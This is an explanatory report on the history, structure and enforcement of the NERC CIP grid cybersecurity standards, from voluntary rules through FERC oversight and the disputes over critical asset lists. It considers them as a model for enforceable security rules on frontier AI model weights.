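# Mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American power grid (NERC CIP) as a precedent for enforceable AI security

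## The grid, its regulators and the question for AI security

The NERC CIP standards are binding rules on cyber and physical security for the companies and public bodies that run North America's high-voltage electricity network. CIP stands for Critical Infrastructure Protection. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, is a private non-profit that writes and enforces the rules, and a US agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), supervises it. FERC approved the first eight standards in January 2008. There are now fourteen, one of them not yet in force, and a utility that breaks a standard in force can face a fine.

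The regime is relevant to AI in two ways. First, AI data centres now use so much electricity that their behaviour can disturb the grid. In October 2026, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026), a legal newsletter, NERC asked FERC to approve new registry categories for the owners and operators of "computational loads", meaning electricity demand from computing equipment. Second, some people concerned about the theft of advanced AI models have proposed regulating the companies that build them the way the grid is regulated.

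### One network, many owners

Power plants generate electricity, the transmission grid carries it over long distances at high voltage, and distribution grids deliver it at lower voltages to homes and businesses. The *bulk power system* is the interconnected network of generation and transmission, without local distribution. NERC uses a more exact term, the *bulk electric system* (BES), which generally covers transmission equipment that runs at 100 kilovolts or more and generators that connect at those voltages. FERC (2026) acknowledges that NERC's definition is narrower than the one in the statute, but relies on it so that companies can be certain which standards apply to them.

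Hundreds of companies own parts of this system, but electrically the parts behave as a few very large machines, mainly the Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec interconnections. Within each interconnection, the big generators turn in sync, and supply has to match demand from second to second. Power spreads over every path open to it, regardless of contracts or company boundaries.

A fault at one utility can black out the customers of another. When a heavily loaded line trips, its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines, some of which belong to other utilities. If one of those is overloaded, protective equipment disconnects it to prevent damage, and the load shifts again, onto fewer lines. Generators may also disconnect if voltage or frequency becomes abnormal, which leaves less supply for the same demand. Engineers call this process *cascading*. In August 2003 a cascade cut power to about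 50 million people in the United States and Ontario.

Because utilities share a network, one that neglects its security keeps the savings while its neighbours carry part of the risk. Customers cannot correct this by choosing a more careful supplier, since that supplier depends on the same network.

### Operational technology

*Operational technology* is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. In a substation, it includes the relays that detect faults, the units that open and close circuit breakers, and the links that carry measurements back to a control centre. It is distinct from information technology (IT), which includes office systems such as email, customer records and payroll.

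Office IT and grid control systems call for different security priorities. Specialists usually describe security in terms of confidentiality (nobody reads what they should not), integrity (nobody tampers with data) and availability (the system works when needed). *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ranks them in that order for a bank or an email system and in the reverse order for a substation. Control messages in a substation often have to arrive within milliseconds, and a delay of seconds can damage equipment or destabilise the grid. A utility usually cannot shut down a substation for an afternoon the way an office can shut down a suspicious server.

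Age makes the problem worse. Utilities often keep control equipment for decades, and much of it was built when nobody expected to connect it to anything. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues write that older devices often lack the computing power for encryption and do not accept remote updates. Many are at isolated, unstaffed sites. Some of the older protocols have no built-in way to check who sent a command, so a forged instruction looks the same as a real one. In December 2016, the malware Industroyer exploited this kind of weakness in Kyiv, sending valid commands that opened circuit breakers and cut power to part of the city.

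Physical isolation once gave such equipment considerable protection. Utilities have since linked their control networks to office networks for remote maintenance, billing and data analysis. The usual defence is a controlled boundary between the two, so that an intruder who gets into the email system cannot move directly to the systems that operate the breakers.

Regulators have had to accommodate old equipment. When FERC approved the first CIP standards, it allowed exceptions where equipment could not technically comply. FERC later wrote in Order No. 919 (Federal Register, 2026) that the purpose was to avoid early retirement or costly replacement of "long-life, legacy operational technology". A company had to apply for the exception, protect the equipment in some other way and plan to end the exception eventually. A rule without these exceptions would have been stricter on paper, but it might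 first have forced working devices off the grid.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Congress created the legal basis for mandatory grid cybersecurity standards in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

- FERC, an independent federal agency, approves reliability standards and oversees their enforcement.
- NERC drafts the standards through a process open to the industry and other interested parties, and enforces them subject to FERC's review.
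- Six regional entities carry out audits, spot checks and investigations in their own parts of the continent: the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC Reliability Corporation, the Texas Reliability Entity and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council.
- Registered entities are the owners, operators and users of the bulk power system on NERC's registry, and they must comply with the standards that apply to their functions.

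FERC counted 1,508 registered entities in June 2025, ranging from large investor-owned utilities to rural cooperatives and municipal power departments. The burden on them is uneven. A system's *impact rating* determines how many requirements apply to it. In its paperwork estimates, FERC assumes about 400 respondents for most of the CIP standards and more than 1,500 for CIP-003, which contains the lighter rules for systems rated low impact.

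If a utility breaks a security standard, the regional entity assesses how much risk the breach created. NERC, the industry's own organisation, may then impose a financial or other penalty. The case next goes to FERC, which can approve the penalty, change it, send it back or open its own enforcement action.

A standard becomes law in several steps. NERC's board adopts a text and files it with FERC. FERC can approve the text or return it (a *remand*), and it can order NERC to submit a standard on a stated matter (a *directive*), but it cannot rewrite the text. NERC explains that each standard comes with an implementation plan, which sets an effective date after approval and may allow more time for particular requirements.

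CIP-003-11 is an example of how long a new version of a standard can take to come into force. It adds protections for low-impact systems, including authentication of remote users and detection of malicious traffic. According to FERC's Order No. 918 in the Federal Register (2026), NERC filed it in December 2024 and FERC approved it in March 2026. Companies must comply from July 2029, about four and a half years after the filing.

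### The CIP standards

Each standard has a number for its subject and a second number for its version, so CIP-003-11 is version 11 of CIP-003. The subjects in the table paraphrase the purposes FERC gives. The dates are for the United States, and most come from ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026), a monthly bulletin on compliance and enforcement. A *BES cyber system* is a group of devices whose loss or misuse could quickly harm the operation of the bulk electric system.

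| Standard | Subject | Latest approved version and start date |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Sorting BES cyber systems by the harm their loss could do | CIP-002-8, July 2028 |
| CIP-003 | Security policy and accountability, with the rules for low-impact systems | CIP-003-11, July 2029 |
| CIP-004 | Staff vetting, training and awareness | CIP-004-8, July 2028 |
| CIP-005 | Electronic boundaries around control systems | CIP-005-8, July 2028 |
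| CIP-006 | Physical access to control systems | CIP-006-7.1, July 2028 |
| CIP-007 | Technical security of individual systems | CIP-007-7.1, July 2028 |
| CIP-008 | Reporting of and response to incidents | CIP-008-7.1, July 2028 |
| CIP-009 | Recovery plans | CIP-009-7.1, July 2028 |
| CIP-010 | Unauthorised changes and checks for vulnerabilities | CIP-010-5, July 2028 |
| CIP-011 | Sensitive information about control systems | CIP-011-4.1, July 2028 |
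| CIP-012 | Data in transit between control centres | CIP-012-2, in force since July 2026 |
| CIP-013 | Risks from suppliers | CIP-013-3, July 2028 |
| CIP-014 | Physical attack on critical substations | CIP-014-4, approved September 2026 |
| CIP-015 | Suspicious activity inside control networks | CIP-015-2, October 2029 |

Until these dates, companies must follow earlier versions of the standards, except for CIP-015, which has no version that applies before October 2028. CIP-003-9, for instance, took effect on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP March 2026 Update Letter* (2026), and CIP-003-10 will replace it for one year before CIP-003-11 takes over. Most of the July 2028 versions come from Order No. 919, in which FERC adapted the standards to *virtualization*, the use of software to run several virtual computers on one physical machine.

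CIP-014 differs from the other CIP standards in its subject, which is physical attack on transmission stations, substations and their control centres. It applies to those whose loss could cause "instability, uncontrolled separation, or Cascading within an Interconnection". Coverage therefore depends on how the loss would affect the whole network, not on the building's value to its owner.

### Guidelines, consensus standards and binding standards

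People use the word "standard" for documents with very different force, and a good deal of confusion about AI security comes from this.

A *voluntary guideline* is advice that a utility can ignore without breaking a rule. NERC still issues guidance alongside its binding rules, and its January 2026 roadmap for the CIP standards recommends more of it, on plans and playbooks for responding to cyber incidents. Information sharing is also voluntary. NERC runs a centre through which companies exchange warnings about threats, and its regional entities expect qualified companies to join. NERC keeps the centre separate from its enforcement staff, presumably because few companies would share damaging information with people who might fine them for it.

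A *consensus standard* is more formal. Interested parties agree on its text in a standards body, often after years of committee work. Two that matter for utilities are ISO/IEC 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security, and IEC 62443, which covers industrial control systems. Under IEC 62443, an operator divides its network into zones and controls the connections between them. An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 27001, but the company seeks certification by choice and risks losing only the certificate and perhaps the customers who insist on it. These documents are binding only when a contract or a law requires compliance.

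A *binding standard* has a law behind it, an authority that can inspect, and a penalty for failure. The CIP standards have all three in the United States. NERC also operates in Canada, but FERC's approval has no force there, and each Canadian jurisdiction sets its own dates. CIP-012-2 took effect in the United States on 1 July 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP July 2026 Update Letter* (2026). The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* lists 1 October as the date for the same standard in that province.

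A standard can be binding without being detailed. The CIP standards largely set objectives and leave the choice of technology and method to the company. In exchange, the company must be able to show an auditor that its choice achieves the objective. FERC estimates that paperwork under the CIP standards takes roughly 833,000 hours a year across the industry and costs about $64 million. A company's documents can be in good order while the systems they describe are not, so complying with a binding, regularly audited standard does not prove that those systems are secure.

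### The question for AI security

A *frontier laboratory* is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of such a model's value is in its *weights*, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, at great expense in computing, until the model performs well. Weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training, and can try to remove the developer's restrictions. The laboratory keeps its own copy, so it may not notice a theft, and it cannot recall the stolen copy. Criminals and foreign intelligence services have reason to want these files, and some are very capable attackers. Yet much of the guidance on protecting weights is voluntary or set by the laboratory itself, which writes a security policy, chooses the level of protection it considers adequate and judges whether it has reached that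 level. The question is whether weights should be regulated more like the grid, with audits, penalties and rules approved by an outside body.

The grid is a plausible place to look for an answer because it posed a similar problem. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, but a failure also harms people who have no say in how those companies spend their security budgets. A harder problem is that most of the people who know how a particular control system behaves work for utilities and their suppliers, so a federal agency that wrote every technical rule alone could easily write bad ones. Congress therefore left the drafting to a body close to the industry and gave the agency the power to approve or reject the rules.

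Order No. 918 shows the downside of that bargain. Only four parties commented on FERC's proposal to approve CIP-003-11: NERC, a group of six trade associations, and two private individuals. The individuals objected that the new version would require companies to detect malicious traffic without adequately specifying what they must do next, and one asked for mandatory response times. FERC declined to add conditions. It found that NERC had "reasonably determined" the scope of the standard, and it encouraged NERC to address response times in its forthcoming guidance. This could be sensible respect for expertise or too much trust in the regulated industry. The order alone does not show which, and FERC would lean towards acceptance in either case because it cannot rewrite a standard.

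On the same day, though, FERC was less accommodating about exceptions to the standards covered by Order No. 919. NERC had proposed letting a company decide for itself that a system could not meet a requirement and choose an alternative protection, with no duty to report it. FERC approved the text but directed NERC to set criteria for these exceptions, make companies report them and send the agency aggregated figures every year. An agency can require such reports without understanding the equipment better than its owner does.

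The comparison with AI is weak at the technical level. Grid security puts availability first, whereas the main concern for model weights is confidentiality. A laboratory that suspects an intruder can cut off access to its weights and accept the lost business, but a utility has to keep the power on. Few of the detailed requirements in the CIP standards would therefore carry over unchanged. The division of labour between industry, standards body and regulator is a better candidate for borrowing.

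## From voluntary guidelines to federal law, 1965 to 2007

The North American grid operated under written reliability rules for almost forty years before US law made them binding. The rules grew out of a blackout in November 1965, when a relay near Niagara Falls disconnected a heavily loaded line and the cascade that followed left about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States without power. The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, recommended closer coordination, and in 1968 the utilities formed the National Electric Reliability Council, which later became NERC.

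### Voluntary rules among monopolies

The Council's member organisations submitted their own operating criteria, and the Council combined them into a common set. It could not punish a utility that ignored the common criteria. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, by two FERC lawyers (First and Faugust, 2025), says the arrangement relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

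This was a reasonable bet at the time. Most utilities were regulated monopolies, and Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) point out in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that they could recover the cost of reliability investments from their customers, plus a generous return. They therefore gained little by skimping. Each utility also had good reason to watch its neighbours, whose failures could spread to its own network. If the power failed, regulators knew which company to blame. The three law professors, who are critics of NERC, add that accountability may never have been as clear as the industry claimed.

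Competition weakened voluntary compliance in the 1990s. Federal policy opened the transmission network to independent generators and traders, so companies that had cooperated as neighbours began to compete for customers. A company that spent more on reliability now risked being undercut by one that spent less, and the neighbour warning it about a problem might also be a rival. NERC could still embarrass a company that broke the rules, but this was a weaker deterrent when breaking them saved money that competitors were spending.

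### A law the industry wanted

In December 1997 a panel convened by NERC concluded that voluntary rules were no longer enough. It recommended an organisation with authority to set and enforce mandatory standards, under an independent board and federal oversight. A Department of Energy task force reached a similar view. The model came from finance, where stock exchanges and brokers' associations police their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

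NERC then drafted legislation, which its board approved in February 1999 after disputes over the role of regional bodies and the balance between state and federal power. According to First and Faugust, the supporters included associations of investor-owned, municipal and cooperative utilities, independent generators, large industrial customers, and the energy trader Enron. Members of Congress put the text into several bills in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but none passed. The reliability provisions had broad support, but they were a small part of much more divisive bills to restructure the electricity market.

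Cybersecurity standards developed separately. In August 2003 NERC's board adopted Urgent Action Standard 1200, a temporary cybersecurity standard prepared under a fast-track procedure. It covered many of the subjects in today's CIP standards, including electronic boundaries, staff training, incident response and recovery plans. It dealt mainly with control centres and left out the control systems and relays inside power stations and substations. Companies certified their own compliance, and NERC had no power to fine them. NERC extended the standard until 2006, when the first CIP standards replaced it. These were also voluntary until FERC approved them in 2008.

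### The blackout of 14 August 2003

NERC had finished work on Urgent Action Standard 1200 before the blackout that changed the law, and the two were largely unrelated. On the afternoon of 14 August, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the operators did not realise this for more than an hour. Meanwhile, high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had let grow too close, and protective equipment disconnected them. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Without alarms, the operators did not see how weak the system had become and did not cut demand in time to save it.

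The failure spread far beyond Ohio shortly after four o'clock. The task force's *Interim Report* (2003) put the lost demand at 61,800 megawatts across eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. First and Faugust put the economic loss at about $10 billion.

The task force had security specialists look for sabotage and hacking, and they found no evidence that malicious actors had caused or contributed to the blackout. The alarm failure was a software fault, and it mattered because people had also failed to trim the trees and neighbouring control rooms did not communicate well.

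Investigators also found that companies' violations of NERC's existing standards had contributed directly to the blackout. More or better guidelines would not have solved that problem. In the letter that opens its final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wrote that "compliance with reliability rules must be made mandatory with substantial penalties for non-compliance", which was also the first of its 46 recommendations. Thirteen others concerned physical and cyber security, even though the investigation had found no attack.

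Congress acted in response to a reliability failure, not a cyberattack. The industry had designed its procedure for writing standards around hazards such as trees and untrained operators, which do not adapt to get around a new rule as attackers do. A standard on tree trimming can therefore take two years to write and still be useful for twenty. Congress applied the same procedure to cybersecurity.

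### What section 215 covers

Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act in August 2005, using NERC's text almost word for word, according to First and Faugust. The section lets FERC certify one *electric reliability organisation* to develop and enforce standards for the bulk power system. In February 2006, FERC issued Order No. 672, which set out how it would use the new powers, and it certified NERC later that year.

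The law applies to "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system". This is wider than FERC's usual authority over electricity rates because it includes municipal utilities and cooperatives that otherwise fall largely outside federal regulation. The law excludes Alaska and Hawaii, which have separate grids.

The law covers cybersecurity through its definition of a reliability standard, which may set requirements for operating existing facilities, "including cybersecurity protection". That phrase is the legal basis for the cyber rules in the CIP standards. The same definition bars any requirement to enlarge facilities or to build new generating or transmission capacity, so NERC can require a utility to protect an existing substation but not to build a spare.

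The exclusion of local distribution leaves those facilities to the states, but it does not automatically exempt the companies that own them. In Order No. 672, FERC explained that such a company may still be a "user" of the bulk power system, and must then comply with the standards for users. FERC declined to define "user" exactly, partly because a definition might leave out a large industrial customer whose behaviour could affect the whole grid.

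FERC may approve a standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". If FERC disapproves any part, it must send the whole standard back. NERC must be independent of the companies it regulates while still giving them fair representation. These two requirements can conflict, and NERC's voting system is designed to meet both. NERC must also provide notice, public comment and a balance of interests when it writes standards.

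FERC first used its power of approval on a large scale in March 2007, in Order No. 693. NERC had proposed 107 standards, most of them converted from its voluntary rules. FERC approved 83, which became enforceable that June, and held the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. It also found that many of the approved standards needed significant improvement and ordered changes to 56 of them.

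In Canada, where FERC's approval has no force, each province has its own arrangement with NERC. Nova Scotia uses NERC's standards, but the provincial regulator decides whether each one applies. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) papers, the regulator signed an agreement with NERC in 2006 on adopting its standards, and a second agreement in 2010 committed the main utility to comply with those the regulator approved. The Northeast Power Coordinating Council, a regional entity that also works in the United States, monitors compliance. In April 2026 NERC's board approved changes to include the province's new system operator.

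### How a standard is made

A project starts with a *standard authorization request*, which describes a reliability problem and the scope of the proposed work. Anyone may submit one, though some of the most important projects now come from FERC orders. A committee elected by the industry decides whether to go ahead and appoints a drafting team, made up mostly of volunteers from utilities and other registered entities. The team posts a draft, takes comments, revises the text and puts it to a ballot.

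NERC groups voters into ten *segments*, or categories of interested parties. At least three quarters of the people who joined the ballot pool must respond, and the draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote. A segment has a weight of 1 if it has ten or more counted votes, and 0.1 per vote if it has fewer. NERC splits each segment's weight according to the share voting for and against, so that a hundred transmission owners cannot outvote a dozen smaller utilities through numbers alone.

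A ballot on one draft of the physical security standard shows the arithmetic. The figures are from NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary*.

| Segment | For | Against | Weight | Weighted vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 43 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.581 |
| Regional grid operators | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| Load-serving entities | 36 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.610 |
| Transmission-dependent utilities | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.545 |
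| Generators | 29 | 26 | 1.0 | 0.527 |
| Brokers and marketers | 22 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.524 |
| Large electricity users | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small electricity users | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Government bodies | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Regional entities | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.400 |

The weighted votes in favour came to about 3.888 out of a possible 6.4, or 60.75 per cent. That was short of two-thirds, although 147 people voted for the draft and 108 against. The count leaves out two other "no" votes because they came without comments.

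The weighting protects smaller industry groups from larger ones, but it does little for people outside the industry. Electricity users and government bodies together had 0.2 of the 6.4 weighted votes available, or about 3 per cent. They could have had more if more of them had taken part, but few people who don't have to comply with the standards have the time or technical knowledge to follow a project like this for a year or longer.

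If a draft passes, NERC holds a final ballot and sends the result to its board of trustees, the last step before FERC. Standards for data centres and other large computing loads passed their final ballot in October 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*).

The standards process can stall at the balloting stage, as it did with PRC-029-1, which governs how wind farms, solar plants and batteries respond to brief disturbances on the grid. Many of them had been disconnecting when they should have stayed online. In 2023 FERC ordered NERC to produce standards on the subject, with the first group due in November 2024. The draft failed several ballots because the industry disagreed over how far to exempt existing equipment that could comply only at prohibitive expense. As the deadline approached, NERC's board used a special procedure for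 the first time, and NERC held a technical conference on the problem. A revised draft then passed, and NERC filed it on time.

### Due weight and directives

The law requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of a standard. FERC has read this phrase more narrowly than NERC's supporters, who have sometimes argued for something close to deference. In Order No. 672, FERC refused to presume that a standard was acceptable just because it had come through an accredited, open process. It also warned NERC against compromises based on the least effective practice in the industry, the "lowest common denominator".

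In 2010, FERC told NERC to fix its rules because it feared that companies could use the ballot to delay or block a change FERC had ordered. NERC and several trade associations objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards and ignoring its duty to give due weight to NERC's expertise. FERC answered that it could defer to that expertise only if NERC explained it, since otherwise there would be "nothing in the record for the Commission to give due weight to". It added that NERC had to respond to an order but could choose how.

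The result was the special procedure that NERC's board later used for PRC-029-1. If the ordinary process does not produce a draft that responds to a FERC order, the board can send the draft back to the committee with instructions, hold a technical conference followed by a vote that needs only 60 per cent approval, or have a draft written directly. The industry still votes on standards, but it can no longer use the ballot to veto what FERC orders.

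FERC issues such orders, or directives, under section 215(d)(5). It may suggest a solution, but NERC can propose an equally effective alternative. In July 2026, for instance, FERC directed NERC to write standards for computational loads and gave it until the end of December to submit rules for registering the owners and operators of those loads.

Directives also let FERC get standards changed even though it cannot edit them itself. It can approve a flawed standard, which then takes effect, and separately order NERC to fix it. Some commenters argued that this amounted to conditional approval, which the law did not provide for. FERC replied that it was taking two actions, each of which the law allowed. Ever since, it has preferred this to sending standards back. First and Faugust count only three standards, three interpretations and one definition that FERC had sent back by 2025. It had issued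 819 directives by March 2016.

This gives FERC more influence over the content of standards than the wording of the statute suggests, though it has to wait for the results. In 2007 NERC estimated that it could write most standards within twelve months. By 2010 standards were taking an average of 21.7 months, and NERC had responded to only about 15 per cent of the directives in Order No. 693. It had cleared most of the backlog by 2016.

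### Changes to the voting rules

NERC has since tried to speed up its standards development. In 2023 FERC approved rules that let NERC's board order a standard in extraordinary circumstances, even without a FERC directive. *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development* (2023), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, presented the change chiefly as a loss of industry influence.

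A larger reform began in 2025, when NERC appointed a 13-person industry task force to review the whole standards process. Henry (2025), in *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*, attributed the decision to recent trouble with standards on winter weather and on wind and solar plants, and to long-standing difficulty keeping up with cybersecurity. In February 2026 the board accepted the task force's recommendations, which include an earlier technical review of proposed projects, fast tracks for urgent ones and a simpler ballot. Curry (2026), in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?*, writes that a body of around 24 members would replace the large ballot pools that now form for each project.

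The American Public Power Association and a group of transmission customers, writing as APPA and TAPS (2025), objected to an earlier draft that would have put nearly all industry participants into three voting segments. They argued that utilities dependent on other companies' lines have distinct interests and deserve a separate vote. The voting rules matter to these utilities because a small municipal utility may have to carry out a requirement that it would have had little chance to resist.

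The existing rules still applied in mid-2026. NERC was collecting comments until 17 June on the changes needed to put the reform into effect, according to *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026). Changes to NERC's rules also need FERC's approval, and changes to the manual that governs the process need the approval of the current voters (APPA, 2025), whose votes the reform would dilute.

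### Whether self-regulation still suits the grid

Macey and colleagues object to self-regulation itself, so a faster ballot would not satisfy them. They argue that self-regulation works when an industry has expertise the government lacks, when its members have reason to police one another, and when their interests match the public's. In their view, the old monopoly utilities came close enough to meeting these conditions, but today's industry does not. Competition has made it harder to say who is responsible for a failure. Dealing with climate change requires knowledge beyond the traditional skills of utilities. NERC's structure also favours established companies, which have helped to produce standards and reports that suit conventional power stations better than renewable energy. Macey and colleagues want reforms that increase direct government oversight. The most direct change to section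 215 would let FERC modify a standard itself instead of waiting for NERC to do it.

Most of their evidence concerns the shift to renewable energy and applies only partly to cybersecurity. They accept that NERC has taken cyber threats seriously, and they regard expertise as the strongest remaining argument in NERC's favour. The owner of a coal plant might prefer rules written for coal plants, but established utilities have no obvious reason to prefer weak security. However, they have to pay for any standards they vote through, and much of the damage from a successful attack would fall on other people.

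First and Faugust, two lawyers at FERC, offer the fullest defence. They argue that the industry's engineers know how the equipment behaves, and that FERC can intervene when the engineers move too slowly or require too little. They attribute much of the tension between FERC, NERC and the industry to the statute, which gives all three a part in the same decisions. They also point out that no blackout caused by trees has cascaded since the standards became mandatory, though they admit this could be luck. Their jobs might incline them to favour FERC's oversight, but they write in a personal capacity and do not hide the failures.

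The most damaging of First and Faugust's accounts concerns winter weather. After a cold spell disrupted power in the south-western United States in 2011, NERC began work on a standard, then dropped it because one of its committees had ranked extreme weather as a low priority, and relied on guidelines and training instead. First and Faugust call the decision to drop the project perhaps one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps". A survey cited by FERC found that as of 2019 a third of the generator owners and operators who responded still had no provisions for winter. In February 2021 a storm in Texas and neighbouring states led to the largest controlled power cut in US history, and hundreds of people died. NERC filed its first cold weather standards that June, and FERC approved them in August.

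FERC could have ordered a standard at any time in that decade but did not, so federal oversight failed to correct the industry's misjudgement. The power to modify standards would not have helped, because there was no standard to modify. It would have been more useful in 2007, when FERC approved 56 standards that it already knew needed changes and then waited years for many of those changes. The choice between the present law and the stronger version depends partly on which kind of failure is more likely in cybersecurity. If NERC files standards that are too weak, FERC could fix them faster by rewriting them itself. If nobody writes a standard because the danger seems remote, someone at FERC has to notice in time and use its existing power to order one.

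## Deciding which systems must be protected, 2008 to 2016

Under the first CIP standards, which FERC approved in January 2008, a utility could avoid nearly all of the requirements by concluding that it owned nothing critical. Seven of the eight standards protected "critical cyber assets", and the other, CIP-002, let each company decide which of its equipment qualified. Over the next eight years, under steady pressure from FERC, NERC replaced most of that discretion with fixed thresholds.

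### What FERC approved and what it struck out

FERC approved eight NERC standards, CIP-002 to CIP-009, in Order No. 706, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). The standards covered topics from identifying assets to recovery plans. About 70 parties had commented on the proposal, and some preferred the National Institute of Standards and Technology's security controls, which federal agencies follow. FERC accepted that those controls might be better but approved NERC's standards anyway, because starting again would have left the grid without mandatory cybersecurity rules for longer.

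FERC also directed NERC to remove two phrases that would have made the standards hard to enforce. One was "reasonable business judgment", which companies could use when interpreting every standard. NERC's guidance explained that courts do not normally replace a company's judgement with their own. The idea comes from corporate law, where judges leave honest business decisions to directors and shareholders bear the losses from mistakes. FERC objected that a mistake in grid security can harm other utilities and their customers, who had no part in the decision.

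Many utilities defended the phrase as a source of flexibility. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, argued that it let companies choose how to comply but not whether to. FERC replied that the requirements were so general that companies would have to make such choices anyway, and that they could consider cost when doing so. NERC itself agreed that the phrase should be removed.

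The other phrase was "acceptance of risk". A few requirements in CIP-007, including the one on software patches, let a company either take an alternative precaution or document that it accepted the risk. A utility could therefore leave a known flaw in a control system and still comply, provided it documented that decision. FERC called this "an uncontrolled exception from compliance".

Public power associations made a reasonable case for some exceptions. A badly tested patch can crash the system it is supposed to protect, so a careful operator may prefer to leave the flaw unpatched for a while. FERC agreed that such cases existed but did not want the company to be the only judge of them. It moved them into the procedure for technical exceptions, where the company had to report its reasons and obtain approval. One commenter, a Mr Brown, warned that utilities would keep accepting risks and stop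 writing them down. This is hard to rule out, although a company with a good reason now had a lawful way to disclose it.

NERC removed both phrases in version 2 of the standards. FERC had wanted the business judgement language removed before audits began. Audits started in July 2009, but the version history in NERC's *CIP-002-8* dates version 2 to September of that year.

### How a company could find nothing critical

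Removing the two phrases did not change who decided what was critical. Under CIP-002-1, a company went through four steps:

1. It devised and documented its own "risk-based assessment methodology", which had to consider control centres, substations, power stations and certain other facilities.
2. It applied the method every year to produce a list of critical assets, meaning facilities whose loss or damage would affect the reliability or operability of the bulk electric system.
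3. It listed the computers and other electronic devices essential to those facilities, but only if they used a routable network protocol or accepted dial-up connections.
4. It had a senior manager or a delegate approve the lists.

The standard set no size or voltage above which a facility automatically counted as critical. Nobody outside the company had to agree with the result. If the third step produced an empty list, the company had no critical cyber assets to protect under the other standards.

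An engineer could reach an empty list of critical assets by applying a respected rule of grid planning, the *N minus 1* criterion. Under this rule, planners design the network to keep working after the loss of any single large element, such as a line or generator. Suppose a utility has ten substations and tests the loss of each one while the other nine are working. If the grid survives every test, the utility concludes that no substation is critical, even though losing three together might cause a cascading failure.

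MidAmerican, a utility, asked FERC whether this method was acceptable. FERC rejected it because it would lead to the "nonsensical result" that no substation or power station needed protection. An attacker can strike several places at once, or cause damage that takes so long to repair that something else fails in the meantime. FERC had a related concern about shared control systems, since a system that could switch off ten substations would be worth protecting even if each substation were unimportant on its own.

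FERC therefore had good reason to expect short lists. Applied Control Solutions, a consultancy, told it that existing methods already led companies to report too few assets. FERC shared the concern but found "no evidence that will be the case", and said it had no accepted method to impose instead. It let companies draw up their own lists and ordered NERC to provide guidance and create an external review.

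The reviewer would be able to add assets to a company's list but not recommend removing any, and its view would prevail in a dispute, subject to a possible appeal. NERC and many utilities opposed the idea and argued that ordinary audits would be enough. FERC answered that auditors would need years to audit every company, and that most of the lists would go unchecked in the meantime.

Entergy, another utility, proposed that NERC describe the adversary companies had to withstand, including its capabilities, and that companies design their protection accordingly. Security specialists call this description a *design-basis threat*. FERC told NERC to consider the proposal, which had the advantage of addressing how strong a defence had to be, as a list of critical assets does not. NERC eventually adopted thresholds based on the harm an attack could do to the grid, not the attacker's skill.

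### The Assante letter

About fifteen months later, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009) provided the evidence that FERC had lacked. The letter reported the results of a survey in which companies certified their own compliance with CIP-002 for the second half of 2008. Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, addressed it to the whole industry on 7 April.

| Companies in the survey | Result |
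|---|---|
| All separate, unaffiliated companies | 31 per cent had at least one critical asset |
| All separate, unaffiliated companies | 23 per cent had at least one critical cyber asset |
| Generation owners and operators | 29 per cent had at least one critical asset |
| Transmission owners | Fewer than 63 per cent had at least one critical asset |

Assante also asked whether it was possible that 73 per cent of the companies in two groups of NERC's phase-in plan owned nothing whose loss would affect the grid.

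These are percentages of companies, not of substations or megawatts, so a rural cooperative with one small substation counts as much as a utility with dozens of large ones. Assante wrote that the overall results were "not altogether unexpected", since most of the smaller companies did not own the most important equipment. That explanation is less convincing for transmission owners. More than a third of these companies, which owned parts of the high-voltage network, said they owned nothing critical. But the survey could not show which of their lists were wrong, and Assante wrote only that companies "may not have" looked thoroughly enough.

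He blamed the way engineers were used to thinking. They planned for one random failure at a time, with a probability they could estimate, and they thought about losing a device but not about someone misusing it. If a relay in a substation breaks, the operator loses one relay, but an intruder might manipulate every relay in that substation, or in several, and might do more damage by operating them than by switching them off.

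Assante also distinguished two ways to compile a list. In an "add in" approach, the company assumes that no asset is critical and adds those it has reason to think are. In a "rule out" approach, it assumes that every asset is critical and removes those it can show are not. The two would produce the same list if the company studied every asset perfectly, but with a limited budget some assets go unstudied, and only the "rule out" approach keeps those on the list. Assante thought that some companies had used the "add in" approach, and he recommended the "rule out" approach instead.

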